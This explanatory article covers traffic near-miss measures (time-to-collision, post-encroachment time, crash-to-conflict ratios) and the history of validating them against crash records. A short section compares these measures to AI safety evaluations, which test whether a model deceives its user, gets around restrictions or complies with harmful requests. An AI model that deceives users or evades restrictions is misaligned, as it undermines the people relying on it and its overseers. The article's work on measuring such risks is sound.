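# Traffic near-miss measures and what they show about proxy metrics for AI harm

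## Near misses, crash counts and AI safety scores: the basic ideas

A surrogate measure is a count of something frequent and observable that stands in for something rare. In road safety, the rare event is the crash, a collision between road users, and the usual surrogate is the traffic conflict, commonly called a near miss. Researchers at General Motors began counting conflicts at intersections in 1967, and teams in North America and Europe have since compared conflict counts with crash records many times, with mixed results. Similarly, people who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for safety can seldom count the harm that worries them, so they score a model's behaviour on a test and treat the score as a proxy for that harm.

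### Why crash counts are poor data

Crashes are rare for any one driver. According to figures from US and Finnish data in *A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective* (Svensson, 1998), someone who drives 20,000 km a year has a near miss about once a month, a crash every seven and a half years, an injury crash once in a century and a fatal crash once in 2,000 years. Individual intersections have few crashes too. *The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984) describes three busy intersections in a Swedish city that averaged between 4 and 10 crashes a year, of which only one or two injured anybody.

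Many crashes are missing from police records. In a telephone survey that NHTSA, the US traffic safety agency, completed in 2010, people described 2,299 crashes, and the police had no report of 697 of them. After weighting the answers, the agency put the unreported share at about 30 per cent. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list some reasons: the drivers settle privately, only one vehicle is involved, or the damage falls below the legal minimum for a report. Police records are more complete for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, but those crashes are the rarest. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* lists 37,654 fatal crashes among the 6.1 million that police recorded that year, or about 0.6 per cent.

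Under-reporting of crashes can make comparisons between places unreliable. Johnsson (2020), in *Surrogate Measures of Safety with a Focus on Vulnerable Road Users*, fitted a statistical model to crash records from signalised intersections in several European countries. After adjusting for traffic, the estimated rate of collisions between cyclists and right-turning vehicles at the Danish junctions was 6 per cent of the Swedish rate. Johnsson did not believe Denmark was that much safer, and attributed the result to under-reporting and the small number of crashes in the data.

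Even with perfect records, crash counts would vary by chance. An engineer wants to know a junction's expected crash rate, the long-run average number of crashes if traffic and layout stayed as they are. Nobody can observe that rate. The Highway Safety Manual's *Fundamentals* (2009), a chapter of a standard American reference for road engineers, treats it as something to estimate, because the count at a site goes up and down from year to year even when the road doesn't change. If crashes occur independently of one another, the count over a given period follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A junction with an expected rate of one injury crash a year would therefore average five crashes in five years, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% would take a hundred crashes, or about a hundred years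 of records at that junction.

The appendix *Illustrating Regression to the Mean* shows how much chance can mislead, using counts of collisions between vehicles and wild animals on 3,699 one-mile stretches of road in Utah. Most of the stretches stayed as they were between 1995 and 2000, and the average hardly changed, from 0.281 crashes per stretch per year in the first three years to 0.279 in the next three. But on the 936 stretches with at least one crash in the first period, crashes fell 14 per cent, from 3,114 to 2,675, while the 2,763 stretches with no crashes in the first period had 431 in the second. An engineer who had put warning signs on those 936 stretches after the first period could have credited the signs with the 14 per cent fall even if they had no effect.

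The Federal Highway Administration's *Regression to the Mean* recommends averaging the latest three to five years of data if conditions at the site have not changed, but they often have. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018) adds that crash records usually describe the outcome but little of what led to it, and that waiting for enough crashes means waiting for people to get hurt.

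### Conflicts and the continuum

Early techniques counted any evasive braking or swerving as a conflict. At a workshop in Oslo in 1977, researchers from several countries agreed on a more general definition: an observable situation in which two or more road users come so close in space and time that they risk colliding if none of them changes course or speed. Grayson and colleagues record the Oslo text as requiring that a collision be "imminent", while Laureshyn and Várhelyi have only "a risk of collision", which would include more events. Under both versions, an observer has to judge what would have happened if the driver had not braked.

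The case for counting conflicts depends on treating traffic events as a continuum of severity, which the Swedish researcher Christer Hydén drew as a pyramid in 1987. Undisturbed passages, in which road users go by without affecting one another, form the base. Slight conflicts, in which somebody on a collision course brakes or turns in good time, come next, followed by serious conflicts, in which the evasive action starts late. Crashes are at the top. If researchers know how quickly events become rarer as severity increases, they can count the common ones and use that count to estimate the number of rare ones.

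Serious conflicts provide far more data than crashes. Svensson reports between 1,000 and 30,000 serious conflicts for every injury crash in police records. At a junction with one such crash a year, that would mean roughly 3 to 80 serious conflicts a day, enough for an observer to gather a useful sample within weeks. But conflicts also become rarer as roads get safer. Laureshyn and Várhelyi cite earlier advice that 30 hours of observation per site was sufficient, and later experience that 75 to 80 hours was barely enough.

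Part of that wide range comes from differences between kinds of conflict. In the Swedish studies that Svensson draws on, cars meeting at right angles had about one injury crash per 8,000 serious conflicts, and cars meeting at smaller angles had one per 36,000. Svensson also watched drivers and pedestrians at two junctions with signals and one without. She found few events at either the mild or the severe end of the scale, so the distribution bulged in the middle instead of forming a pyramid. She suggests that frequent encounters of fairly high severity may prevent the most severe ones by keeping people alert. Three junctions are thin evidence for that idea, but if she is right, places with more near misses do not always have more crashes.

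Researchers also disagree about whether conflicts and crashes belong to the same sequence of events. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, contrast two models. In one, a conflict is the situation just before anybody reacts, and it may or may not develop into a crash. In the other, a conflict is what remains after a successful reaction. In this second model, an analyst knows how close two cars came only once they have missed each other, so the event could never have been a crash. Johnsson and Laureshyn call the grounds for predicting crashes from conflicts of this kind "quite shaky".

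Svensson replies that nobody should infer anything from a single conflict. Among many similar conflicts at the same site, small differences in speed or attention decide which end badly. She cites Hydén's comparison of conflicts with injury crashes, in which some events had the same speed and the same time left when the evasive action began, but ended differently. This is decent evidence for measuring a conflict at the moment somebody reacts, but much weaker evidence for measuring how narrowly two road users missed each other.

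### Time-to-collision and post-encroachment time

*A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures*, which covers 386 studies of intersections from 2010 to 2019, found that two measures of closeness, both expressed in seconds, were the most widely used whatever the purpose of the study.

Time-to-collision (TTC), which goes back to Hayward's 1972 paper *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, is the time left before two road users collide if both keep their present course and speed. For one car following another, that is the gap divided by the difference in speed. Suppose a car at 15 m/s is 10 m behind a car at 10 m/s. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so the TTC is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 seconds. TTC changes from moment to moment, and analysts usually keep the lowest value. If the driver behind slows to 10 m/s, the gap stops closing and TTC is undefined.

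Post-encroachment time, or PET, is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another entering it. If one car leaves the crossing point at 12.4 seconds in a video and another enters it at 13.6 seconds, the PET is 1.2 seconds. A PET of zero or less means a crash. Measuring PET doesn't require predicting where anyone was heading, and the two cars may never have been on a collision course.

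This is why the measures can give conflicting results for the same event. If both cars in the PET example held a steady speed throughout, they were always going to miss each other by 1.2 seconds, so there is no TTC to calculate, and an analyst who relies on TTC would overlook the event. In a second example, a driver doing 10 m/s is 12 m from a crossing point when another car creeps across it, so the TTC is 1.2 seconds. The driver brakes hard, stops before the crossing point, then sets off again and reaches it five seconds after the other car has left. The PET is 5 seconds, so an analyst who relies on PET would see nothing unusual.

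Such disagreements are common in real traffic. At one Danish intersection in Johnsson's data, cyclists and turning vehicles had about 51 encounters a day. The PET was under 2 seconds in 39 of them, but only 7 involved a collision course, and fewer than 2 had a TTC under 2 seconds. Across the whole study, Johnsson could calculate a TTC for only 35 per cent of situations.

Both measures are also incomplete. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models* notes that a low TTC indicates a more likely collision but not necessarily a more severe one, since a slow bump and a fast impact can have the same TTC. Grading the seriousness of a near miss is a separate problem. The assumption of constant speed also fails when drivers are about to slow down anyway, as most do when turning a corner.

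### Exposure

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as vehicles passing through a junction or encounters between road users. A busy junction tends to have more conflicts and more crashes than a quiet one simply because more people use it. This difference in exposure alone can produce a fairly strong correlation between conflicts and crashes, regardless of how dangerous the conflicts were.

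Johnsson checked for this using one day of video from each of nine Scandinavian intersections, and measured how much of the variation in estimated crashes each count accounted for.

| Daily count at each site | Share of variation in estimated crashes (R²) |
|---|---|
| All encounters | 0.73 |
| TTC under 3 s | 0.58 |
| TTC under 2 s | 0.49 |
| TTC under 1.5 s | 0.05 |
| PET under 5 s | 0.76 |
| PET under 2 s | 0.59 |
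| PET under 1 s | 0.00 |

If near misses and crashes lie on a continuum, the closest calls should track crashes best, but here they tracked them worst. Limits in the data explain some of this. There were only one to three events a day with a TTC under 1.5 seconds, too few to support a firm conclusion. The crash estimates also came partly from a model that used traffic volume, which favours a plain count of encounters. But a PET under 1 second was common, with 13 to 64 cases a day at each site, so a shortage of events cannot explain the zero on the last line. Nine sites are too few to settle the matter, but a conflict count should at least track crashes better than a simple traffic count does.

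### Three tests of a surrogate

Validation means testing a surrogate against the outcome it stands for, which can be done in several ways. An analyst can test whether junctions with more conflicts have higher expected crash rates or, which is harder, whether conflicts predict the number of crashes. The analyst can also test whether conflicts and crashes change together when the road is altered, which is what matters to an engineer deciding whether a new layout has worked.

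For prediction, the usual starting point is a formula that the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer proposed in 1982 and that Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, restate:

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio

The ratio is the number of crashes per conflict of the same type, and estimating it is called calibration. The formula is useful only if researchers can estimate the ratio precisely enough and it stays much the same across places and times.

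The Swedish ratios show that a surrogate measure can track changes at one junction but still rank different junctions wrongly. A junction with 16,000 serious right-angle conflicts a year should have two injury crashes, while one with 36,000 conflicts at smaller angles should have one. Ranking them by conflicts makes the second junction look more than twice as bad, although it is safer. But if an engineer halves the conflicts at either junction and the ratio holds, crashes there will also halve.

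Traffic signals show the opposite failure. Svensson notes that signals greatly reduce the main conflicts at a junction, while crashes fall by less, partly because some people drive or walk through on red. A crash-to-conflict ratio that worked well before the signals went in would therefore predict too few crashes afterwards. The conflict count would still correctly indicate that crashes fell. Johnsson calls this weaker property relative validity and argues that it is worth testing for, since comparing just two sites or designs can provide evidence of it.

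A near-miss measure that predicts crashes well may still rank sites incorrectly, unless its predictions hold for each site. A ratio of crashes to near misses fitted to a whole city can give the right yearly crash total and still be wrong for every junction.

Validation studies most often report correlation, which is an unreliable guide to whether a surrogate is valid. It can be high because of exposure alone. Davis and colleagues explain that it can also be low when the surrogate is perfect, because crash counts are so noisy. For example, if two junctions have 8,000 and 10,000 right-angle conflicts a year, and there is on average exactly one injury crash per 8,000 conflicts, their expected rates are 1 and 1.25 injury crashes a year. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the junction with more conflicts will still have fewer crashes than the other in about three years out of ten. In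 1986, Hauer and his colleague Per Gårder proposed a more practical standard, under which a conflict technique is valid if its estimates of the expected crash rate are right on average and don't vary too much. They would judge the technique against the alternatives, including an estimate from the site's own crash history.

### AI evaluations as surrogates

AI safety evaluations also measure one thing in place of another. Testers send a model harmful requests and record the share it declines (the refusal rate), or try to trick it into complying and record the share of attempts that succeed (the attack success rate). They test its knowledge of dangerous subjects such as virology, and put it in simulated workplaces to see whether it deceives its user or gets around a restriction. These scores stand in for harms such as a person carrying out an attack with a model's help, or a model sabotaging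 real work.

Those harms are seldom counted, for several reasons. The most serious may never have happened. Others happen after the conversation ends, when a user acts on an answer and the developer never learns the result. Even when investigators find a case, they may be unable to tell whether the person would have caused the harm without the model. Exposure is easier to establish, at least for the developer, who can count the queries that a hosted model answers. The harm rate, which is the probability that a single query or task leads to the harm, is usually unknown. Traffic researchers can compare conflict counts with police records, although those are incomplete, but no comparable record exists for most of these AI harms.

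## Counting brake lights at American intersections, 1967 to 1975

In *Traffic Conflict Characteristics* (1967), Perkins and Harris described the first formal procedure for counting conflicts at intersections. They worked at General Motors Research Laboratories, which wanted to know whether General Motors cars performed differently in traffic from other makers' cars. According to *The Development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*, a British thesis, the laboratory rejected continuous filming and the study of near misses before settling on counting evasive actions.

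Perkins and Harris counted an evasive action when a driver's brake lights came on or another vehicle forced a driver to change lanes. They sorted conflicts into five types by manoeuvre. In a left-turn conflict, a driver turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle, which has to brake or swerve. In a weave conflict, a driver changes lanes in front of another vehicle. In a cross-traffic conflict, a driver crosses or turns into the path of a vehicle with the right of way. In a rear-end conflict, one vehicle slows unexpectedly and the next has to brake or change lanes. The fifth type was running a red light, which counted even if nobody else was near.

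A survey took one day and covered two opposite approaches to an intersection. Two observers parked 100 to 300 feet back, and one counted conflicts while the other counted traffic. They watched one approach for 15 minutes, then spent 15 minutes writing up the results and moving to the other. They alternated for about ten hours, which gave two and a half hours of data for each approach.

An observer can count brake lights without judging how dangerous anything was. But the lights come on at decelerations below a tenth of gravity, so a cautious tap on the pedal counts the same as an emergency stop. Drivers who accelerate to avoid a collision, or who never react, are not counted. Perkins and Harris also found that about 5 per cent of brake lights did not come on when vehicles stopped at signals.

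### The test in three states

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tested the technique with the highway departments of Washington, Ohio and Virginia, and its engineer William Baker reported the results in 1971. *Evaluation of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (Glennon and Thorson, 1975) reviewed that test for the same agency. Observers counted conflicts on 886 approach legs before the states made improvements and on 420 afterwards. Baker's abstract, reprinted in *Review of Traffic Conflicts Technique Studies* (van den Hondel and Kraay, 1980), gives totals of 392 intersections before and 173 after. The states had already picked these intersections for improvement because of their crash records, so the sample was not typical of American roads.

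Baker calculated how closely the conflicts of each type correlated with crashes of the same type.

| Intersections | Number | Weave | Left-turn | Cross-traffic | Rear-end | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junctions with signals | 14 | -0.207 | -0.128 | -0.170 | 0.075 | -0.172 |
| Four-way with signals | 122 | 0.360 | 0.661 | 0.209 | -0.018 | 0.410 |
| T-junctions without signals | 94 | 0.294 | 0.432 | 0.830 | 0.410 | 0.837 |
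| Four-way without signals | 106 | 0.159 | 0.459 | 0.602 | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| All, including other layouts | 392 | 0.356 | 0.546 | 0.429 | 0.154 | 0.458 |

The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for in a straight-line fit. The overall correlation of 0.458 therefore means that conflicts accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in crashes. Using the conflict count to estimate crashes at one of these intersections would reduce the typical error by only 11 per cent, compared with guessing the average every time. At T-junctions without signals the share was 70 per cent, which would be impressive if it held up. The negative correlation at T-junctions with signals is not statistically significant, since with 14 sites a correlation has to reach about 0.53 in either direction.

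Even where conflicts correlated better with crashes, using them to choose sites would lead to many mistakes. Oppe (1977), in *Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique*, took one of Baker's scatter plots, with a correlation of 0.653, and marked the 30 per cent of intersections with the most conflicts. Some of these were not among the 30 per cent with the most crashes, and some intersections with many crashes were not marked. If both counts followed a bell curve, a correlation of that size would make about four in ten of the marked intersections wrong choices.

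Rear-end conflicts had the weakest correlation with crashes of any type, at 0.154, which explains about 2 per cent of the variation. They are also very common. Zegeer and Deen, in *Traffic Conflicts as a Diagnostic Tool in Highway Safety*, used the General Motors procedure in Kentucky and found that rear-end conflicts made up between 46 and 64 per cent of the total on the two main approaches to one intersection, mostly because of congestion. A total count can therefore consist largely of the type least correlated with crashes. FHWA's data had only 3 crashes per 100,000 rear-end conflicts, compared with 20 per 100,000 cross-traffic conflicts. The engineers Campbell and King found the same problem in 1970 at two rural intersections, where drivers kept braking behind vehicles that were waiting to turn but nobody had reported a rear-end crash. Conflicts and crashes there showed no correlation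 until rear-end conflicts were left out, which raised it to 0.80, although Oppe points out that this figure was based on six pairs of numbers.

Baker concluded that conflicts and crashes were associated, and that observers could find an intersection's safety faults faster and more reliably by counting conflicts than by conventional methods. He expected the technique to be especially useful at quiet rural junctions, where few crashes are recorded, and to lead to cheaper repairs because it located problems more precisely. He also thought that counting conflicts soon after a repair could show whether the repair had worked.

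Glennon and Thorson accepted only one of these conclusions, that conflicts and crashes were associated, and their judgement seems right. A correlation across hundreds of intersections can't show that an observer at one of them has found the right fault. Testing that would require comparing the observers' diagnoses with the crashes that followed. A fall in conflicts after a repair is also weak evidence of success until somebody has shown that crashes fall too.

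### Traffic volume as a rival explanation

Glennon and Thorson suspected that much of the correlation came from differences in exposure between busy and quiet intersections, so they obtained FHWA's raw data to check. They used the 94 T-junctions without signals, where Baker had reported his best result.

Their first finding was that the correlation came out at 0.59, against the published 0.84. They did not explain the difference, but it cuts the share of variation that conflicts accounted for from 70 per cent to 35. They then calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how closely conflicts and crashes would correlate among junctions with the same traffic volume:

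partial correlation = (r_ac − r_av × r_cv) ÷ √[(1 − r_av²)(1 − r_cv²)]

Here r_ac is the correlation of crashes (accidents, in their notation) with conflicts, r_av that of crashes with volume, and r_cv that of conflicts with volume. The result was 0.35, which means that conflicts accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in crashes that volume did not. A raw correlation of 0.59 would fall to 0.35 if crashes and conflicts each correlated with volume at about 0.61, which is not an extreme dependence on traffic.

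A Canadian study that Glennon and Thorson also reviewed gives a worse result for conflicts. P. J. Cooper of the Ministry of Transport analysed 59 intersections without signals, at each of which observers had counted conflicts for two 14-hour days. Crashes correlated with conflicts at 0.453, almost the same as FHWA's overall figure, but with total traffic at 0.670. Conflicts correlated with traffic at 0.570. Putting these three numbers into the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.12 between crashes and conflicts, controlling for traffic. When Cooper divided both counts by traffic volume, their correlation was -0.078, indistinguishable from zero.

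Several researchers had proposed using conflicts to rank intersections by danger. Glennon and Thorson replied that traffic volume would rank intersections by number of crashes about as well. Engineers need to find intersections with more crashes than others of the same kind and traffic volume, because those are the ones a repair is likely to help.

Zegeer and Deen disagreed that conflict counts only measured traffic volume. On nine approaches to five Kentucky intersections, volume explained an average of 37 per cent of the variation in conflicts between quarter-hours. When they compared hourly averages across approaches, it explained 26 per cent. They traced most of the conflicts to faulty layout, badly timed signals or a lack of capacity. This is reasonable evidence that conflict counts reflect more than volume, but the remaining variation could be chance, or congestion that seldom leads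 to a crash. Zegeer and Deen compared conflicts with traffic, and only a comparison with crashes, like Cooper's, can show whether that variation is related to safety.

### Ohio and Washington carry on

Ohio's transportation department kept working on the technique after the federal test, because the equations FHWA had fitted to all three states did not suit its mostly rural data. By mid-1973 it had counts from 611 approaches and had fitted new equations to predict the number of crashes in two years. Paddock (1974) concluded from this work, in *The Traffic Conflicts Technique*, that the technique was sound. The equations came within 1.2 crashes a year of the recorded figure for half of the approaches, and within 4.2 for 95 per cent.

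But the equations included much more than conflicts. The one for approaches with signals had six terms, and four of them measured traffic: average daily volume, and three counts of "opportunities", meaning the number of conflicts that the traffic could have produced. The other two terms used conflicts. One of those, total conflicts per ten opportunities, had a negative coefficient, so more conflicts lowered the predicted number of crashes. Signs like this are hard to interpret when the terms overlap so much, but they hardly support the idea that conflicts predicted crashes. Glennon and Thorson found that the equations responded more to the traffic terms than to the conflict terms, and concluded that the Ohio results confirmed a link between crashes and traffic that many earlier studies had already found.

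The equations fit poorly even with both conflicts and traffic terms. Oppe reports that they explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in crashes, and gives the size of Paddock's data set as 922 points. Glennon and Thorson tried conflicts without the traffic terms at 38 unsignalled T-junctions in Ohio and found correlations of between 0 and 0.27 with the crash rate.

A better test would have been to fit the equation with traffic alone, then add conflicts and measure the improvement. Oppe made a similar comparison, without conflict data, in a companion paper, *Some Notes on: "What Tasks Is a Traffic Conflicts Technique Intended For?"* (1977). At 24 Dutch intersections, crashes in one period correlated with crashes in the next at 0.650. The product of the traffic volumes on the two roads did nearly as well, at 0.588. Past crashes alone explained about 42 per cent of the variation in later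 crashes, and adding the traffic product raised this to about 52 per cent. Conflict counts would have to improve on those figures to be worth the cost of observers.

Washington's highway department applied the technique to 272 more intersections and sorted the 240 with crash data into priority groups by the number of conflicts an hour. The group with 40 or more averaged 23.4 crashes in three years, and the averages fell steadily to 6.3 in the group with nine or fewer. But averaging hides the differences between intersections in the same group, and the correlation between conflicts and crashes across all 240 was only 0.42. The top groups probably also contained busier intersections. Left-turn conflicts had the highest correlation with matching crashes of any type in the three-state data, at 0.546, but the lowest in Washington's, at 0.13.

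The department's researchers blamed part of the weak correlation on the crash records, which varied a lot from year to year. Oppe reports correlations of 0.62 to 0.69 between one year's crashes and another's at the same Washington intersections. In a companion paper, he corrects for this noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the crash record's own correlation from one period to the next. If the crash record's correlation is 0.65, Washington's 0.42 rises to 0.52, or 27 per cent of the variation, so unreliable crash counts explain some of the weakness but not most of it.

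### How many counts an engineer would need

Glennon and Thorson looked into this because they were planning experiments on ways of controlling access to roadside driveways, and hoped to use conflicts to measure how many crashes each would prevent. They made six sets of observations at driveways, each consisting of five-hour counts on five days. Counts at the same site typically differed from their average by about 23 conflicts. They used this variation to calculate how many counts they would need to detect a given change with 95 per cent confidence.

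At a site with 50 conflicts in five hours, an engineer would need 26 counts before a repair and 26 after it to detect a 25% fall in conflicts, or 162 before and 162 after to detect a 10% fall. At a busier site with 200 conflicts in five hours, ten counts before and ten after would be enough to detect a 10% fall. These numbers are optimistic because the formula controls only the risk of seeing a change that isn't there. With that many counts, an engineer would still miss a real change of exactly the stated size about half the time. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly twice as many counts.

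Estimating a change in crashes from the conflicts was even harder. Using the scatter in FHWA's data, Glennon and Thorson calculated that 100 observations would give the reduction in crashes to within 16 percentage points, and 300 to within 9. These figures may be too pessimistic for a before-and-after study of a single intersection, because they include differences between intersections. Glennon and Thorson concluded that, with existing data, ranking sites, diagnosing their faults or measuring the effect of repairs would require impractically large samples. They asked for better definitions and for data sorted by traffic volume and layout, but did not reject counting conflicts.

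### Serious conflicts only

The most promising results in both reviews came from Britain, where B. R. Spicer of the Road Research Laboratory had graded conflicts by severity, from precautionary braking at grade 1 to a serious collision at grade 5. He counted conflicts as serious from grade 3, which meant rapid braking or swerving with no time for a controlled manoeuvre. At one rural junction in 1971, the rank correlation with past injury crashes by time of day was 0.87 for serious conflicts and 0.015 for all conflicts. By location within the junction, it was 0.93 for serious conflicts and 0.70 for all conflicts.

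Spicer then studied six junctions and found that the number of serious conflicts in ten hours roughly equalled the number of injury crashes in three years. Glennon and Thorson called so close a fit "unbelievable", given how much depended on the observers' judgement and how different the junctions were. Traffic volume does not obviously explain the fit, since the rank correlation between traffic and crashes at the six sites was only 0.15.

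Oppe concluded that serious conflicts had done better than conflicts of all severities, and that research on them was still very limited. He noted that Spicer's 0.93 came from six measurements at a single junction, and that their ordinary correlation was 0.80. With six points, an ordinary correlation must reach 0.81 to be statistically significant. Oppe also objected to treating significance as proof of validity. A correlation that differs from zero may be enough when a researcher is looking for causes of crashes, but a substitute for crash counts needs a correlation close to 1.

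Grading severity also requires the judgement that counting brake lights had avoided, and Oppe's companion paper shows how inconsistent grading could make conflict counts worse than crash counts for estimating the expected crash rate. In his example, crash counts from two periods correlate at 0.50, so one period's count correlates with the expected crash rate at 0.71. A perfectly consistent conflict count would correlate with that rate at 0.80. If repeated conflict counts correlate with each other at 0.90, their correlation with the expected crash rate drops to 0.76, which is still higher than the crash count's. If they correlate with each other at only 0.70, it drops to 0.67, and the engineer should use the crash record instead.

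## Predicting crashes from conflicts in Kansas City, 1982 to 1985

In 1981 the Federal Highway Administration hired the Midwest Research Institute to measure how many crashes go with a given number of conflicts. Migletz, Glauz and Bauer of the institute describe the work in the agency's report, *Relationships Between Traffic Conflicts and Accidents* (1985). In the summer of 1982 their observers counted conflicts at 46 intersections in and around Kansas City, spending four days at each, from Monday to Thursday between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. The team also collected police crash reports for all 46 intersections from 1979 to 1981, and for eight of them from 1982.

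The observers used a stricter definition than General Motors' brake-light rule. They counted a conflict when one driver did something unusual that put another at risk of a collision unless the second driver took evasive action. They sorted conflicts into 12 types by manoeuvre. Stopping for a red light was not unusual, so it did not count as a conflict even if the driver behind braked hard or swerved. About 10 per cent of the crashes at intersections with signals happened this way, and no conflict type matched them.

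The team included less serious conflicts in the study, although limiting it to serious ones had looked like the most promising approach in Britain. An earlier project at the institute had found that conflicts with a TTC below 1.5 seconds were extremely rare at American intersections, and fewer than a third of the Kansas City crashes injured anyone. There would have been too few serious conflicts and too few injury crashes to compare.

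Police recorded 1,292 crashes at the 46 intersections in three years, an average of 28 each, but Migletz and colleagues could use only 319, or about seven per intersection. Most of the others happened at night, between Friday and Sunday, or on a wet or icy road, or they involved only one vehicle or matched none of the 12 conflict types.

Leaving out wet roads mattered because rain seems to change the ratio of crashes to conflicts. On wet roads, crashes between a vehicle slowing to turn left and the one behind it made up a larger share of all crashes, while conflicts of the same type made up a smaller share of all conflicts. A ratio from dry days would probably predict too few of these crashes in the rain.

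### Eight crash-to-conflict ratios

The team divided the intersections into four classes. Of those with signals, 12 were busy, with more than 25,000 vehicles a day, and 14 had medium traffic of 10,000 to 25,000. Of those without signals, ten had medium traffic and ten were quiet, with 2,500 to 10,000 vehicles a day.

Three groups of conflicts had enough data for a ratio. In a same-direction conflict, a driver has to brake or swerve because the vehicle ahead slows, turns or changes lanes. In an opposing left-turn conflict, a driver turns across oncoming traffic. In a through cross-traffic conflict, a driver goes straight across the path of a vehicle that has the right of way.

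To calculate a ratio, the team scaled each intersection's daily conflict count up to three years of Mondays to Thursdays, then divided the three-year crash count by the result. For example, the busy intersection with the most left-turn conflicts had 55.48 a day, or about 34,700 in three years, and 18 left-turn crashes, so its ratio was about 520 crashes per million conflicts. The ratio for a class is the average of its intersections' ratios.

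The table gives the eight ratios and the team's correlations of crashes with conflicts and with traffic. An asterisk marks a correlation significant at the 10 per cent level.

| Type | Intersections | Crashes per million conflicts | Correlation with conflicts | Correlation with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Signals, busy | 1.4 | 0.563* | -0.009 |
| Same direction | Signals, medium | 2.7 | -0.171 | -0.194 |
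| Same direction, left turns only | No signals, medium | 15 | 0.231 | 0.675* |
| Opposing left turn | Signals, busy | 671 | 0.586* | -0.247 |
| Opposing left turn | Signals, medium | 185 | 0.249 | 0.483* |
| Opposing left turn | No signals, medium | 212 | -0.277 | 0.698* |
| Through cross traffic | No signals, medium | 735 | 0.011 | 0.475* |
| Through cross traffic | No signals, quiet | 489 | 0.517* | 0.717* |

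The ratios differ by a factor of about 500 between types and vary widely within each type. For seven of the eight types, the ratio's standard deviation between intersections is larger than its average. Three busy intersections with signals had no left-turn crashes in three years, but two had less than one left-turn conflict a day and the third had 29.

Averaging the ratios also introduced a bias. It gives an intersection with few conflicts as much weight as one with many, and where conflicts are very rare, a crash or two produces a very high ratio. For left turns at busy intersections with signals, multiplying the conflicts by the ratio of 671 crashes per million conflicts gives 111 crashes in three years, but police recorded 73. Applying all eight ratios to the intersections they came from gives about 275 crashes, a third more than the 206 recorded. Dividing total crashes by total conflicts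 would have avoided the bias.

Migletz and colleagues gave no ratio for through cross traffic at signals, because these conflicts occur only when somebody runs a red light. They estimated that an observer would have to watch all four approaches to an intersection for a week to see one such conflict with a vehicle coming from the right. But police recorded 89 through cross-traffic crashes at signals, more than a third of the usable crashes there. All four fatal crashes in the records were also between vehicles going straight across each other's path. The team suggested counting red-light running as a surrogate. Perkins and Harris had included it among their conflicts in 1967. The eight ratios leave out through cross-traffic crashes at signals and cover only 16 per cent of all crashes at the 46 intersections.

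### Why a total conflict count misleads

To show what the ratios mean for a driver, Migletz and colleagues combined them with traffic counts and rounded heavily.

| Type | Intersections crossed per conflict | Crashes per million conflicts | Intersections crossed per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 20 | 10 | 2 million |
| Opposing left turn | 750 | 350 | 2 million |
| Through cross traffic, no signals | 600 | 600 | 1 million |
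| Through cross traffic, signals | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |

At signals, a driver meets a same-direction conflict 500 times as often as a cross-traffic conflict. By these figures, though, the driver's chances of the two types of crash differ only by a factor of two, because a same-direction conflict is much less likely to end in a crash.

The rounding makes the risks look more equal than they were. All the intersections together had 39 same-direction crashes, which is about 2 per million conflicts, not 10. That is one crash for roughly every 9 million intersections crossed. There were 125 opposing left-turn crashes and 140 through cross-traffic crashes. Through cross traffic had about 3.6 times as many crashes as same-direction traffic but less than a hundredth as many conflicts.

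Adding all the conflicts together therefore hides most of the danger. Same-direction conflicts made up 95 per cent of the total but matched only 12 per cent of the usable crashes, while through cross-traffic conflicts made up 0.7 per cent and matched 44 per cent of the crashes.

The average busy intersection with signals had 990 same-direction conflicts a day and 22 opposing left-turn conflicts. Under the study's ratios, the left-turn conflicts account for about nine-tenths of the expected crashes of these two types. Turning lanes that halved the left-turn conflicts would reduce the total count by about 1 per cent and expected crashes by 46 per cent. Smoothing the traffic flow to remove a tenth of the same-direction conflicts would reduce the count by 10 per cent but expected crashes by less than 1 per cent, so an engineer who chose between the projects by total count would pick the one that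 prevents fewer crashes.

The total number of conflicts also largely reflects traffic volume. Same-direction conflicts averaged between 45 and 50 per thousand vehicles in all four classes of intersection, so an engineer who already knows the traffic volume learns little from counting them.

### The test at eight intersections

Sorting conflicts by type did not produce strong correlations. Conflicts correlated significantly with crashes in three of the eight cases, using a lenient threshold that one in ten unrelated measures would pass by chance. These results are no more convincing than Baker's from the three-state test. Traffic volume correlated significantly with crashes in five cases. The team had matched the volume measure to each manoeuvre. For left turns, for example, the measure combined the numbers of turning and oncoming vehicles.

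Migletz and colleagues considered correlation the wrong test, so they used a different one. They picked two intersections at random from each class and recalculated the ratios without them. They then estimated the 1982 crashes at these eight intersections in two ways, from the conflict counts and from the average of the previous three years' crashes. The estimate was 18.20 crashes from conflict counts and 19.64 from crash history, compared with the 20 that police recorded.

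The estimates for individual intersections were much less accurate. All 20 crashes fell in six of the 16 combinations of intersection and conflict type.

| Location | Type | From conflicts | From crash history | Recorded in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (Holmes and 75th) | Same direction | 0.38 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 19 (Holmes and 75th) | Opposing left turn | 3.88 | 8.33 | 9 |
| 20 (Troost and 75th) | Opposing left turn | 6.51 | 3.33 | 2 |
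| 12 (Oak and 75th) | Opposing left turn | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 46 (James A. Reed and Gregory) | Through cross traffic | 0.70 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 33 (Main and 79th) | Through cross traffic | 0.87 | 1.33 | 2 |
| The other ten combinations | | 5.19 | 4.32 | 0 |
| Total | | 18.20 | 19.64 | 20 |

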